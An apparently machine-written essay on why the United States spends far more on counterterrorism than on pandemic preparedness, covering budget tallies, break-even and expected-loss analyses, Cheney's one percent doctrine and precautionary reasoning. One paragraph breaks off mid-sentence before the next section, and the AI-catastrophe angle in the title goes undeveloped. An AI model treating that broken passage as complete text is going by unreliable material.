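# Why states overspend on terrorism and underprepare for pandemics, and what this suggests about AI catastrophe

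## What states spend on terrorism and on pandemics

Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and its allies have spent very large sums on counterterrorism and far less on pandemic preparedness. Counterterrorism spending is public money for preventing, fighting or limiting terrorist attacks. Pandemic preparedness is what a state pays for before an outbreak, including disease surveillance, stockpiles, vaccine capacity and hospital readiness. *The health-security nexus*, an article by Nima Gerami and Amanda Moodie published by the Blavatnik School of Government in the first year of COVID-19, puts American counterterrorism spending at an average of $186.6 billion a year over fifteen years, and spending on programmes to prevent pandemics and infectious diseases at $1.39 billion.

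Deaths show the opposite pattern from spending. The Stimson Center's *Counterterrorism Spending* counts 100 people killed by jihadist attacks in the United States between the September 11 attacks and early 2018. COVID-19 had killed more than 545,000 Americans by the time of KFF Health News' 2021 analysis, *How the US Invested in the War on Terrorism*.

The ratio between those two budgets, about 134 to one, is close to the highest that any choice of what to count could produce. Excluding the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria and including everything the US government classifies as health security lowers it to roughly five to one. Whether even that is too much is disputed, since the spending may be the reason terrorism has killed so few people. The comparison is also relevant to AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or permanent loss of human control caused by AI, because such a disaster might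 be a deliberate attack by humans or might, like most pandemics, happen without an attacker.

### Four features that separate the threats

Terrorism and pandemics differ in so many ways that the contrast in budgets explains little by itself. Most proposed explanations rely on one of four features.

Terrorists intend harm and can adapt to defences. In December 2001 a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his shoe. American screeners began to check shoes, and in 2009 another man boarded a plane with explosives in his underwear. Viruses also change, and sometimes get past a vaccine, but they do so through mutation and selection, with no plan that an intelligence service could discover.

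Dread is the feeling that a risk is uncontrollable, catastrophic and horrifying. Psychologists measure it by asking people to rate hazards on these qualities. People rate nuclear reactor accidents high and bicycles low, regardless of how many people each kills per year.

Attributability is how easily people can trace a harm to those responsible for it. The FBI named the nineteen September 11 hijackers within days of the attacks, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from.

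Salience is how readily a vivid, recent example comes to mind. Avian influenza was salient in 2005, when, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, it made headlines around the world and President George W. Bush took notice of natural pandemics.

Attributability is different from blame, which is how easily people can trace a *failure to prevent* the harm to an official or a government. People could attribute the September 2001 attacks to al-Qaeda, and they blamed the FBI and the CIA for missing the plot. A natural outbreak has no perpetrator, but officials can still attract plenty of blame for it. The KFF Health News analysis faulted President Trump by name for sidelining medical experts in 2020. It also faulted two decades of thin public health budgets, for which it was much harder to name anyone because several presidents and Congresses had each cut a little.

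### Counting counterterrorism

The most thorough total for US counterterrorism spending comes from a study group of former budget officials and security analysts, which the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, convened in 2017. The group counted $2.8 trillion over fiscal years 2002 to 2017, about 15 percent of discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year. Annual spending rose from $16 billion in 2001 to a peak of $260 billion in 2008, then fell to $175 billion in 2017.

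Most of this money went to war. Emergency and "overseas contingency" funding for the Pentagon, which paid for the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, came to $1.7 trillion, or 60 percent of the total. War-related spending by the State Department and the foreign aid agency added $138 billion. Homeland security spending across all departments came to $979 billion, and other counterterrorism aid to about $11 billion.

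Without the wars, about $1 trillion remains, or some $62 billion a year. Spending including the wars fell by a third between 2008 and 2017, while homeland security spending rose from $65 billion to $71 billion, with a peak of $74 billion in 2009. There is a fair case for excluding at least some of the war spending. The United States invaded Afghanistan to defeat al-Qaeda and the government that sheltered it, but the Bush administration justified the invasion of Iraq by citing weapons of mass destruction, and both wars turned into long counterinsurgencies.

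The Stimson group acknowledged that its total is imprecise. Some ordinary spending inflates it, because a 2011 law capped that spending but exempted war spending, so Congress and the Obama administration moved everyday costs into the war account. The Pentagon's non-war spending in that account grew from $10 billion to $18 billion between fiscal 2014 and 2017. Omissions lower the total, which excludes most classified work, spending by states and cities, the long-term care of wounded veterans, and around $8 billion a year in the regular budget of the special operations forces. Each agency also decided which of its programmes counted as homeland security. The Defense Department's share, $232 billion, went mostly to protecting critical infrastructure, including its own bases.

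### Counting preparedness

The US federal budget has no line for pandemic preparedness. The closest category is health security, which *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes as covering natural epidemics, major disasters, accidental releases, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism. Crystal Watson and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tallied this spending each year from nearly 200 programmes in twelve departments. The Trump administration requested $13.6 billion for fiscal 2019, down from the estimated $14.24 billion Congress provided for fiscal 2018, according to *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2018).

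Only part of that is for pandemics. The Johns Hopkins researchers sorted the programmes into five groups: biosecurity (attacks and accidents with biological agents), radiological and nuclear security, chemical security, pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, and general preparedness for many hazards. General preparedness took 56 percent of the request, about $7.6 billion. The other four groups, including pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, shared about $6 billion.

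Gerami and Moodie's $1.39 billion is a narrow figure, since it leaves out laboratories and hospital programmes that any pandemic response would use, while $13.6 billion is too wide, since it includes antidotes for nerve gas. The terrorism and health security totals also very probably overlap, because the Stimson group's homeland security figure includes $71 billion from the health department, most of it for catastrophic threats and emergency preparedness. The $186.6 billion is Stimson's $2.8 trillion total, which includes the wars, divided by fifteen, but the series covers sixteen fiscal years, which gives $177 billion a year. The five-to-one ratio compares the $71 billion for homeland security in 2017 with the "almost $13 billion" that *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports for health security that year.

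The death tolls depend less on definitions. The Stimson group's count of 100 deaths, about six a year, leaves out the nearly 3,000 people killed on 11 September 2001 and anyone killed by attackers other than jihadists. Adding the 11 September deaths brings the total for two decades to only around 3,100. COVID-19 killed more than half a million Americans in about a year, and the toll later passed one million.

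Pandemic spending exceeds counterterrorism spending once emergency response is counted along with preparedness. KFF Health News put the federal aid that Congress approved to contain COVID-19 and its damage at more than $5 trillion, well above Stimson's total for counterterrorism, even with the wars included. That money came after the virus had arrived.

### Where the budgets stood in 2026

The Stimson series relied on a yearly homeland security analysis by the White House budget office. Congress replaced that requirement with a report on cybersecurity, and the last analysis came with the fiscal 2017 budget request, so no one can extend the series to the present on the same basis. The budget of the Department of Homeland Security is a poor substitute, because much of it has little to do with terrorism. *25 years after 9/11* (Rowland, 2026) traces that budget from about $31 billion in the department's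 first full year to the $118 billion that the Trump administration requested for 2027, with a cumulative cost of $1.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion from 2003 to 2025. Amy Pate, who directs a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, told Rowland that the department is largely not a terrorism-prevention agency, since most of its money goes to borders, immigration, customs, cybersecurity and disasters. In 2025 the department ended $18.5 million in terrorism-prevention grants while its overall budget was growing.

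The word "terrorism" has come to cover more. In February 2025 the State Department designated eight Latin American criminal groups, including the Sinaloa cartel, as foreign terrorist organisations. Work against drug smuggling can now count as counterterrorism, so a new estimate of total spending could rise steeply even if the effort against al-Qaeda and Islamic State did not change. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes money for a new FBI-led centre on domestic terrorism, and Truthout described the request as the largest counterterrorism increase in years. IBTimes UK's *Trump Asks Congress For Massive Counterterrorism Budget Targeting 'Anti-Americanism' And Ideological Dissent* reported a figure of $12.5 billion, but that is the request for the whole FBI, which works mostly on ordinary crime and counterintelligence.

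Enacted budgets for pandemic preparedness are public and fairly flat. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives the core budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR, 2026) published its budget lines in an operating plan.

| Enacted funding, millions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
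|---|---|---|
| CDC core public health programmes | 9,248 | 9,227 |
| ASPR, total programme level | 3,655 | 3,693 |
| – advanced development of vaccines, drugs and tests (BARDA) | 1,015 | 1,050 |
| – Project BioShield (purchases against designated threats) | 825 | 850 |
| – Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 |
| – pandemic influenza | 315 | 308 |
| – Hospital Preparedness Program grants | 240 | 240 |

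The administration had asked Congress to cut the CDC's budget from $9.2 billion to $4.1 billion, according to NACCHO, the association of county and city health officials, although the request also moved many CDC programmes to a new agency. Congress refused, but the CDC still lost about 3,600 staff, some 28 percent, between late 2024 and May 2026, according to a report by the advocacy group Trust for America's Health, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*. Erin Abramsohn, a former CDC official who now runs a disease-prevention network, estimated in Truthout's *Experts Sound the Alarm* that states and localities had lost $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds since January 2025, and that another $2.3 billion in research grants on COVID-19, vaccines and preparedness had ended or stalled.

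The agencies think this flat funding is far too low. In ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), four health agencies estimated that they need $66.9 billion over fiscal 2025 to 2029 for vaccines, drugs, tests and stockpiles against pandemics and deliberate attacks. They received $6.7 billion in 2025. If funding stayed at the level of the President's 2026 request, they would fall $33.5 billion short. Congress then enacted about $675 million more than that request for ASPR's development and stockpile lines, which would reduce the gap by about $2 billion over three years. The agencies made their estimate without regard to competing priorities. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP, in *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, that it offers no cohesive plan for what to do first if Congress provides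 less.

The administration has again asked for deep health cuts for 2027. Faust (2026) predicted in October, in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, that Congress would reject them a second time. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own health bill on 16 November.

Britain shows a similar pattern with smaller sums. Gerami and Moodie report that its government spends more than £2 billion a year on counterterrorism across departments, and that it cut public health funding by £850 million between 2014 and about 2020. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is annual spending and the second is a reduction, and public health covers much more than pandemics. Unlike the American case, the British one includes an official ranking of risks. The government placed infectious disease in the top tier of its national risk assessments in both 2010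 and 2015 and published a biological security strategy in 2018, yet it kept cutting public health funding.

The sums are even smaller in poorer countries. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. In 2014, only a third of countries said they met these standards. The upper estimate of $3.4 billion a year is less than three weeks of homeland security spending in 2017, based on the Stimson group's total.

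### Panic and neglect

Spending on pandemic preparedness is usually said to follow a cycle of panic and neglect, a name that comes from *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, published in December 2017 by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness with World Bank and Wellcome Trust support. Governments spend heavily when a serious outbreak occurs, then cut the budget as news coverage fades and finance ministries turn to needs that voters can see, until the next outbreak. Peter Sands, who chaired the group, gave a reason for the neglect besides poor memory, which is that when preparedness works, nothing happens. Participants in the *Southeast Asia Strategic Multilateral Dialogue on Biosecurity* argued that a programme may even lose its funding because it prevented an outbreak, since officials conclude that the threat has gone and nobody has a good way to measure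 an epidemic that did not occur.

American preparedness funding has tended to rise after emergencies and then fall. In January 2002, after the September attacks and the anthrax letters, President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill, and *Giants on Clay Feet* describes a brief surge of spending on state and local laboratories. Federal preparedness grants to states and localities then fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, before adjusting for inflation, according to the KFF Health News analysis. Grants that prepare hospitals for disasters shrank consistently from 2003 to 2018, according to *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020). After 2005, avian influenza brought hundreds of millions of dollars for vaccines but no stable funding for routine public health work, and the 2008 recession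 brought further cuts. When COVID-19 reached the United States, about three-quarters of counties had no epidemiologist to track disease. Four years later, Congress was taking back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money in a package that gave the national stockpile an extra $15 million (Axios, 2024).

Fading memory does not fully explain the decline in preparedness funding, because counterterrorism funding did not decline in the same way. The country had no second attack on the scale of September 2001, and successful counterterrorism also means that nothing happens. Yet homeland security spending in 2017 was more than twice its 2002 level and within a few billion dollars of its peak, while the preparedness grants that Congress created after the 2001 attacks had lost more than a quarter of their value. Failed plots such as the shoe and underwear bombs may have kept the memory fresh, though public health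 had its own near misses in SARS, the 2009 influenza and Ebola. Counterterrorism also gained a large permanent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, which employs about 250,000 people. That is roughly the number of public health workers that some experts, in 2021, thought the United States was short of.

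## Is the spending out of proportion to the risk?

The gap between the two budgets would make sense if a dollar spent against terrorism prevented far more harm than a dollar spent against pandemics. Checking this requires the expected loss from each threat, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and the share of that loss that the spending prevents. Nobody has a reliable probability for a large terrorist attack, so critics of counterterrorism spending have mostly used break-even analysis, which starts from a measure's cost and calculates how many attacks the measure would have to prevent to justify that cost.

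### How many attacks the money would have to stop

The best-known calculation is in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), by the political scientist John Mueller and the civil engineer Mark Stewart. It counts only what the United States had added since 2001. By 2009 the federal government was spending $50 billion a year more on homeland security than before the attacks, after inflation, and about $15 billion more on intelligence against terrorism at home. States and cities were spending another $10 billion. The total of $75 billion leaves out well over $100 billion a year for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, as well as private security, airport delays and the economic drag of new regulations.

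Their formula for the benefit of a security measure has three terms:

benefit = probability of a successful attack × loss from the attack × share of the risk removed

If the benefit has to equal the cost, the formula can be rearranged to give the number of attacks a year at which the money pays for itself:

attacks needed per year = cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

Mueller and Stewart had no measurement of how much risk security measures remove, so they assumed figures. In their estimate, the police and intelligence work in place before 2001, together with a more watchful public, removes half the risk of terrorism, and the new spending removes another 45 percent, leaving 5 percent. They meant this to be a generous estimate of what the spending achieves. Michael Sheehan, a former counterterrorism chief of the New York police, had written that the big successes after 2001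 owed little to the new programmes. Crew and passengers stopped both the shoe bomber and the underwear bomber, and a street vendor reported the car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

Mueller and Stewart took $100 million as a high estimate of the loss from an attack like the one in Times Square, had the bomb gone off. Dividing $75 billion by $100 million times 0.45 shows that the new spending would break even at 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, or more than four a day. The London bombings of July 2005 killed 52 people and cost at most $5 billion, and for attacks of that size the break-even number is 33 a year. If one such attack a year would otherwise have succeeded, each dollar of the new spending buys three cents of benefit. The attacks of 11 September cost about $200 billion, so the break-even number is 0.83 a year, which Mueller and Stewart round up to one.

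The 1,667 figure counts the attacks that would succeed each year in a country with no defences at all. Out of every 100 of these, the older measures and public vigilance stop 50, the new spending stops 45, and five get through. To break even, the new spending would therefore have to stop 750 attacks a year, which is $75 billion divided by $100 million. At that break-even point, a country with the older measures but without the extra $75 billion would suffer 833 successful attacks a year. This number is more useful to a government deciding about the extra money, because the older police work would go on either way. The last column of the table makes this correction, which halves every requirement.

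| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed, Mueller and Stewart's formula | Attacks needed if older measures stay in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Square 2010, had it succeeded | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 833 a year |
| London 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year | 17 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.83 a year | one every 2.4 years |
| Nuclear device in a port | $1 trillion | one every 6 years | one every 12 years |
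| Nuclear device at Grand Central Terminal | $5 trillion | one every 30 years | one every 60 years |

Even after the correction, small and medium-sized attacks cannot justify the spending. In the years after 2001, Islamist extremists killed some 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones. Mueller and Stewart value 500 road deaths at $3.2 billion, or $6.4 million each, and at that rate the yearly toll comes to less than $2 billion. Deaths from terrorism might deserve more weight, since Americans value preventing them almost twice as highly as preventing deaths in natural disasters, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*. But doubling the value of every life would at most halve the number of attacks needed to justify the spending, to a little over 400 a year for the Times Square type.

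### Expected losses from pandemics

This kind of calculation is easier for pandemics because there is a long record of them. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) uses the method insurers use to set flood premiums. For each level of severity, it estimates the chance that a pandemic at least that bad will occur in a given year. Its estimates for moderate pandemics draw on influenza outbreaks since the 1700s, six of which killed 0.03 to 0.08 percent of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million deaths in 2017. The 1918 influenza killed at least 1.1 percent. A model built for the insurance industry put the chance of another pandemic on that scale at 0.5 to 1 percent a year.

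Fan and colleagues added up severity times probability along the curve and got 720,000 expected deaths a year. Most years have no pandemic deaths, and most of the average comes from rare, severe events. They then valued these lives using studies of how much money people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of dying. The total was about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of world income. Earlier studies that counted only lost income had found about $80 billion.

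*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) widens the estimate to all pathogens. It uses a dataset of 476 epidemics since 1600, in which the ratio of large to small epidemics has stayed fairly stable. The overall frequency has changed, so the paper estimates it from the last twenty years, seven of which had an epidemic large enough to count. Together, the ratio and the frequency imply about a 1 percent chance each year of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. The paper puts the expected loss at $712 billion a year: $519 billion from deaths, $112 billion from lost output and $81 billion from lost schooling.

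The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Halving the frequency of pandemics cuts it to $356 billion, while lowering the discount rate from 4 to 2 percent raises it to $2.1 trillion. The output figure comes from a line fitted to only five outbreaks (1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19), so its support is thin even if the line fits well. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan's *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), an earlier version of the work, put the estimate at $800 billion, including $130 billion for the European Union.

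*Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, cites a 2023 model by Madhav and others in which respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, more than three times Fan and colleagues' figure. According to *Global health 2050*, Madhav's group simulated tens of thousands of ways a virus might emerge and spread, so their estimate does not rest on historical death counts alone.

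Preparedness is cheap compared with these losses. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan costed a programme to build enough spare vaccine capacity to immunise 70 percent of the world within six months of a new virus appearing. It would need about $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. Spreading the initial sum over time at their 4 percent discount rate adds $2.4 billion a year, bringing the total to $7.4 billion a year. The programme would break even if it removed about 1 percent of the expected loss, or 2 percent if pandemics are half as frequent as they estimate. This calculation slightly understates the cost, because a government would still have to buy more capacity once a pandemic began. In their full model, which includes those purchases and the risk that vaccines fail or people refuse them, the programme yields a net gain of more than $500 billion over waiting until the virus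 arrives.

These figures are not directly comparable with Mueller and Stewart's, because the losses are worldwide and the counterterrorism budget is American. Fan and colleagues put the expected loss in rich countries at a little over 0.3 percent of national income, with only 28,000 of the 720,000 expected deaths occurring there. If the United States is typical of rich countries, its expected loss was about $55 billion a year in 2015, from influenza alone. The health agencies requested $66.9 billion over five years, or $13.4 billion a year, so the spending would have to prevent about a quarter of that loss to break even. That is a much higher threshold than the 1 percent for the worldwide vaccine programme, though vaccines and stockpiles would also help against coronaviruses and deliberate attacks.

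Glennerster and colleagues also found that a vaccine programme by the United States alone would leave the country $61 billion better off than waiting. That one-time total is less than a single year of the added homeland security spending. So the case for preparedness is strong even for one country acting alone, but most of the very large gains go to the world as a whole.

### If the spending is the reason for the low death toll

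A defender of counterterrorism spending can accept all these figures and still think the money well spent, because guards may well deter a terrorist, whereas stockpiling masks does not stop an influenza outbreak from starting. Few deaths might then mean that the threat was small or that the defences worked, and we cannot tell which from the death toll alone. Counting foiled plots doesn't help much either, since it misses the plots that people were deterred from starting. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 11 September attacks, said that the hardest part had been getting his men into the United States, and that may be harder now.

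W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who has spent his career measuring how much people pay to avoid risks, declined to call the spending excessive. In a 2007 interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he said that estimates of the chance of an attack were "all over the map", and that it is very hard to decide how much to spend on prevention without knowing how likely or deadly an attack would be. The economist Bryan Caplan, who quoted the interview in his Bet On It post *Viscusi on Risk Analysis of Terrorism*, was puzzled. He thought a century of experience had already shown terrorism to be a small problem, and asked how much longer Viscusi wanted to wait.

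Viscusi then sent Caplan his estimates, which appear in Bet On It's *Viscusi Speaks*. His median estimate for deaths from domestic terrorism in the coming year was zero, and his mean was 50. Caplan concluded that the country was spending more than a billion dollars per life saved. A reader commenting at Econlib (2007) pointed out his mistake: the estimate of 50 deaths already assumes that the government keeps spending. Dividing the budget by the deaths that still occur doesn't give the cost per life saved, which depends on how many more people would die without the spending.

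Mueller and Stewart compare terrorism with a yearly risk of death of one in 100,000, which regulators often treat as the point where a hazard starts to become unacceptable. To reach that level, terrorism would have to kill more than 3,000 Americans a year, 35 times the actual rate. Defending the budget on these grounds means believing that every year without it, the country would suffer one attack like 11 September or eighteen like the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Mueller and Stewart argue that the plots uncovered in the United States since 2001 would have done much less harm than that even if all of them had succeeded.

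The uncovered plots are weak evidence against deterrence, for the reason already given, but the record from before 2001 is better evidence. Mueller and Stewart's estimate that an American has a one in 3.5 million chance each year of dying in a terrorist attack uses data from 1970 to 2007, mostly from before the new budgets existed. If only post-2001 spending were holding back a large supply of capable attackers, more of them should have turned up in the three decades before it. Al-Qaeda was arguably a new kind of enemy in the late 1990s, which would make the older record out of date, but the FBI reported in 2005 that it had not found any true al-Qaeda sleeper cells in the country.

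Other countries also provide a rough check. Mueller and Stewart report that Britain seems to face a considerably greater threat from its own residents than the United States does, yet Britain, Canada and Australia each spend proportionately less than half as much on homeland security. None of them has suffered attacks close to the scale of 11 September every year. The comparison is imperfect because these countries all benefit from American intelligence and the wars, and the United States may be the more attractive target.

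An enemy's ability to adapt also makes some of the spending less effective. If guards at one building only send the attacker to another, they move the harm without preventing it. Adaptation is a good reason to think that cutting the budget could invite attacks, but an equally good reason to doubt that hardening particular targets makes the country safer. It favours police and intelligence work, which follows the attacker, over barriers, which protect one place.

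### How large the tail would have to be

The other serious defence is that terrorism is a heavy-tailed risk, meaning that a few very large events dominate the total harm, so the toll in most years understates the risk. Viscusi's own guess, with a median of zero and a mean of 50, implies that rare, bad years account for nearly all the deaths. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard, in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (2013), fitted heavy-tailed distributions to the death tolls of attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They estimated that there had been an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack as large as 11 September in that period. So an attack of that size was not a statistical anomaly, and another could happen.

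The new spending would be justified only if the true expected loss from terrorism were some fifteen times what the record from 1970 to 2007 shows. The spending is supposed to remove nine-tenths of whatever risk the older measures leave, so that risk would have to amount to an expected loss of about $83 billion a year for the spending to be worth $75 billion. The record includes the 11 September attack, which cost $200 billion, but that averages out at a little over $5 billion a year, and all the other attacks add little.

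More attacks of that size will not close the gap. Clauset and Woodard's range implies roughly one somewhere in the world every 90 to 340 years, and the break-even rate is one in the United States every 2.4 years. A nuclear explosion might. At $5 trillion, a bomb at Grand Central Terminal would have to be likely enough to happen about once in 60 years under the older measures, and the new spending would have to prevent nine in ten of them. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so there is no record with which to refute someone who believes this. Mueller and Stewart's reply is that such a person should want the money spent on nuclear terrorism in particular, whereas the great bulk of homeland security spending goes on much smaller attacks. I think this is the right answer, and

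## The one percent doctrine

The best-known argument for heavy spending against an unlikely nuclear attack comes from Dick Cheney, vice president under George W. Bush. In November 2001 the director of the CIA told him that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden and his deputy in Kandahar a few weeks before the September attacks. According to Time, Cheney replied that the country needed a new way to deal with a "low-probability, high-impact event". Later in the briefing he said that if there was even a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

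The journalist Ron Suskind reported the scene in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*. In the passage, Cheney adds that the matter is "not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence". Suskind concluded that the administration treated suspicion as enough reason to act, and that this rule shaped its decisions for years. The quotations rely on people's memories of the meeting, and a Christian Science Monitor reviewer complained in *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?* that the book has too many re-created conversations.

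### Taking one percent seriously, and treating it as 100

Cheney may have meant only that a government shouldn't ignore a one percent chance of a nuclear attack, which is ordinary expected-loss reasoning. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener 2006) gives an example in which terrorists have a one percent chance each year of killing 500,000 people with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, or $32.5 billion at $6.5 million a life, the value the paper uses elsewhere for Americans. A measure that removed the whole risk would be worth up to that much a year, and one that removed a tenth of it would be worth $3.25 billion.

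Taken literally, though, Cheney's words mean that the government should respond as if it knew the attack was coming. The loss to prevent is then all 500,000 deaths, or $3.25 trillion, which is a hundred times the expected loss and more than the federal government spent on everything in 2001. Stern and Wiener allow for a "catastrophe premium" because people seem to mind one mass killing more than the same number of separate deaths. They suggest that 5,000 expected deaths in a single attack might count as much as 50,000 ordinary ones. Even with that premium, the literal reading overstates the loss tenfold.

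Under the literal reading, making an attack less likely also has no value unless its chance falls below one percent. A programme that cut the chance of this attack from 50 percent to 2 percent would save 240,000 lives on average, but the government would treat the attack as certain both before and after. The government also couldn't set priorities. If it had a hundred unrelated suspicions, each with a one percent chance of being true, it would mount a full response to all of them, though on average 99 of the suspicions would be false.

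Cheney was right that a government needn't wait for a preponderance of evidence, which in law means that something is more likely than not. But his one percent was the chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda, which would still have had to succeed at several more steps before a bomb exploded. Suppose only one such collaboration in a hundred ended in an explosion. Mueller and Stewart put the loss from a bomb at Grand Central Terminal at $5 trillion, so a one percent chance of collaboration would still mean an expected loss of $500 million, enough to pay for a great many investigators. A proportionate response to the campfire meeting would therefore still be vigorous. Treating the chance as a certainty would add only measures that cost far more than the risk justifies.

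### Scoring targets at the Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security also played down likelihood, through its scoring formula. It often scored a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack together out of 80, scored the likelihood of an attack out of 20, and added the two scores (Mueller and Stewart 2011, *Terror, Security, and Money*). It should have multiplied them, because risk is probability times loss. Two invented targets show the difference, assuming the scores are proportional to real losses and probabilities.

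| Target | Vulnerability and consequences (out of 80) | Likelihood (out of 20) | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote dam | 72 | 1 | 73 | 72 |
| City railway station | 40 | 18 | 58 | 720 |

The station's expected loss is ten times the dam's, yet adding the scores ranks the dam first. A target that no terrorist would attack could still score 80 and rank above both. Likelihood can change the total by at most 20 points, so a bad enough outcome puts a target first almost regardless of how likely an attack is.

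The official record is less clear than Mueller and Stewart's account. They relied on the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology*, a 2007 report on how the department ranked states and cities for grants. The formula it describes for fiscal 2004 and 2005 added threat, critical infrastructure and population density, with population density counting three times as much as threat in 2004. From 2006 the department defined risk as a product, and the split of 20 and 80 percent dates from fiscal 2007, after that change. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, described the new method as multiplication in *Homeland Security* (2008) and found it generally reasonable.

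Still, weighting threat at 20 percent and consequence at 80 percent makes little sense if the two scores are multiplied, because the weights would change every city's result by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. They matter only in a sum. Mueller and Stewart may well be right that the scores were added in 2007 too, but only the earlier use of addition is beyond dispute.

The auditors also faulted the department for giving every state and city the same vulnerability score, 1.0, on the grounds that terrorists can move freely around the country. A city whose likely targets were almost impossible to attack successfully therefore ranked as high as one with no defences. GAO later reported that the agency that runs the grants began to include more information on vulnerability in 2011.

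Even a correct ranking of places by risk wouldn't show whether the place at the top needs any money. Mueller and Stewart point out that New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, and also more likely to suffer a tsunami. A government would want to know how likely the tsunami is before paying for a sea wall.

### When nobody knows the odds

A better defence of Cheney is that calculating expected loss requires a probability, and in November 2001 nobody had a reliable one. Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. For uncertainty, some of them recommend a rule called maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of probability neglect, the habit of focusing on how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. Yet in his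 later work on catastrophe he accepts that maximin can be reasonable when officials cannot assign probabilities and the worst case is disastrous. The cost of the precaution also matters, since a government that spent without limit to avoid one catastrophe would have no money left to prevent others.

The record of American intelligence lends this defence some support. Stern and Wiener cite eleven cases, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003, in which a country's weapons programme was more advanced than analysts had believed. An agency that has underestimated threats so often has a reason to act on thin evidence. Deterrence, the usual alternative to acting early, works badly against people who are willing to die and have no territory to threaten.

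Environmentalists have long made a similar argument. The precautionary principle, which governments endorsed at the Rio conference in 1992, holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. An essay in the London Review of Books (2004) described Tony Blair's case for the Iraq war as requiring anyone who plays down a possible disaster to prove that it won't happen. Stern and Wiener note that the usual political positions had reversed. Bush opposed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change because the science was incomplete, while many Europeans who favoured early action on the environment wanted firmer evidence before a war.

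Maximin doesn't justify the literal doctrine, however. It is a rule for people who cannot estimate the probability of a danger, whereas Cheney's rule starts with a probability and then ignores it. If officials can tell a one percent chance from a fifty percent chance, they know enough to respond differently to each. Applying maximin also requires considering the worst outcome of the response. The security analyst Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, observes that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. In his example, a nuclear power plant might melt down, but a country that doesn't build it might run out of electricity. The maximin argument is strongest for cheap measures with few side effects, such as locking up nuclear material, and weakest for an invasion.

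### The risks that precautions create

Precautions can create new dangers. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, give the example of airport security so tedious that people drive instead. Driving is much more dangerous than flying, so the checks could cause more deaths than they prevent. Stern and Wiener mention that restricting information about pathogens to keep it from terrorists can make natural outbreaks worse.

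They propose judging any precaution by weighing the reduction in the risk it targets, and any other benefits, against its cost and the new risks it creates. This test applies even when the threat turns out to be real, because the precaution may still do more damage than the threat would have. It can also favour acting on a threat that is only suspected.

Their main example is Iraq. Bush said in 2002 that the country could not wait for "the smoking gun that could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". The United States invaded in March 2003, and in January 2005 it officially ended its search for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without finding any. The administration had seemed to expect the war to cost less than $100 billion, but direct spending had passed $150 billion by mid-2005. By then Iraq Body Count, a group of independent researchers, had counted about 24,000 civilian deaths,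 and a household survey in *The Lancet* had put the number closer to 100,000.

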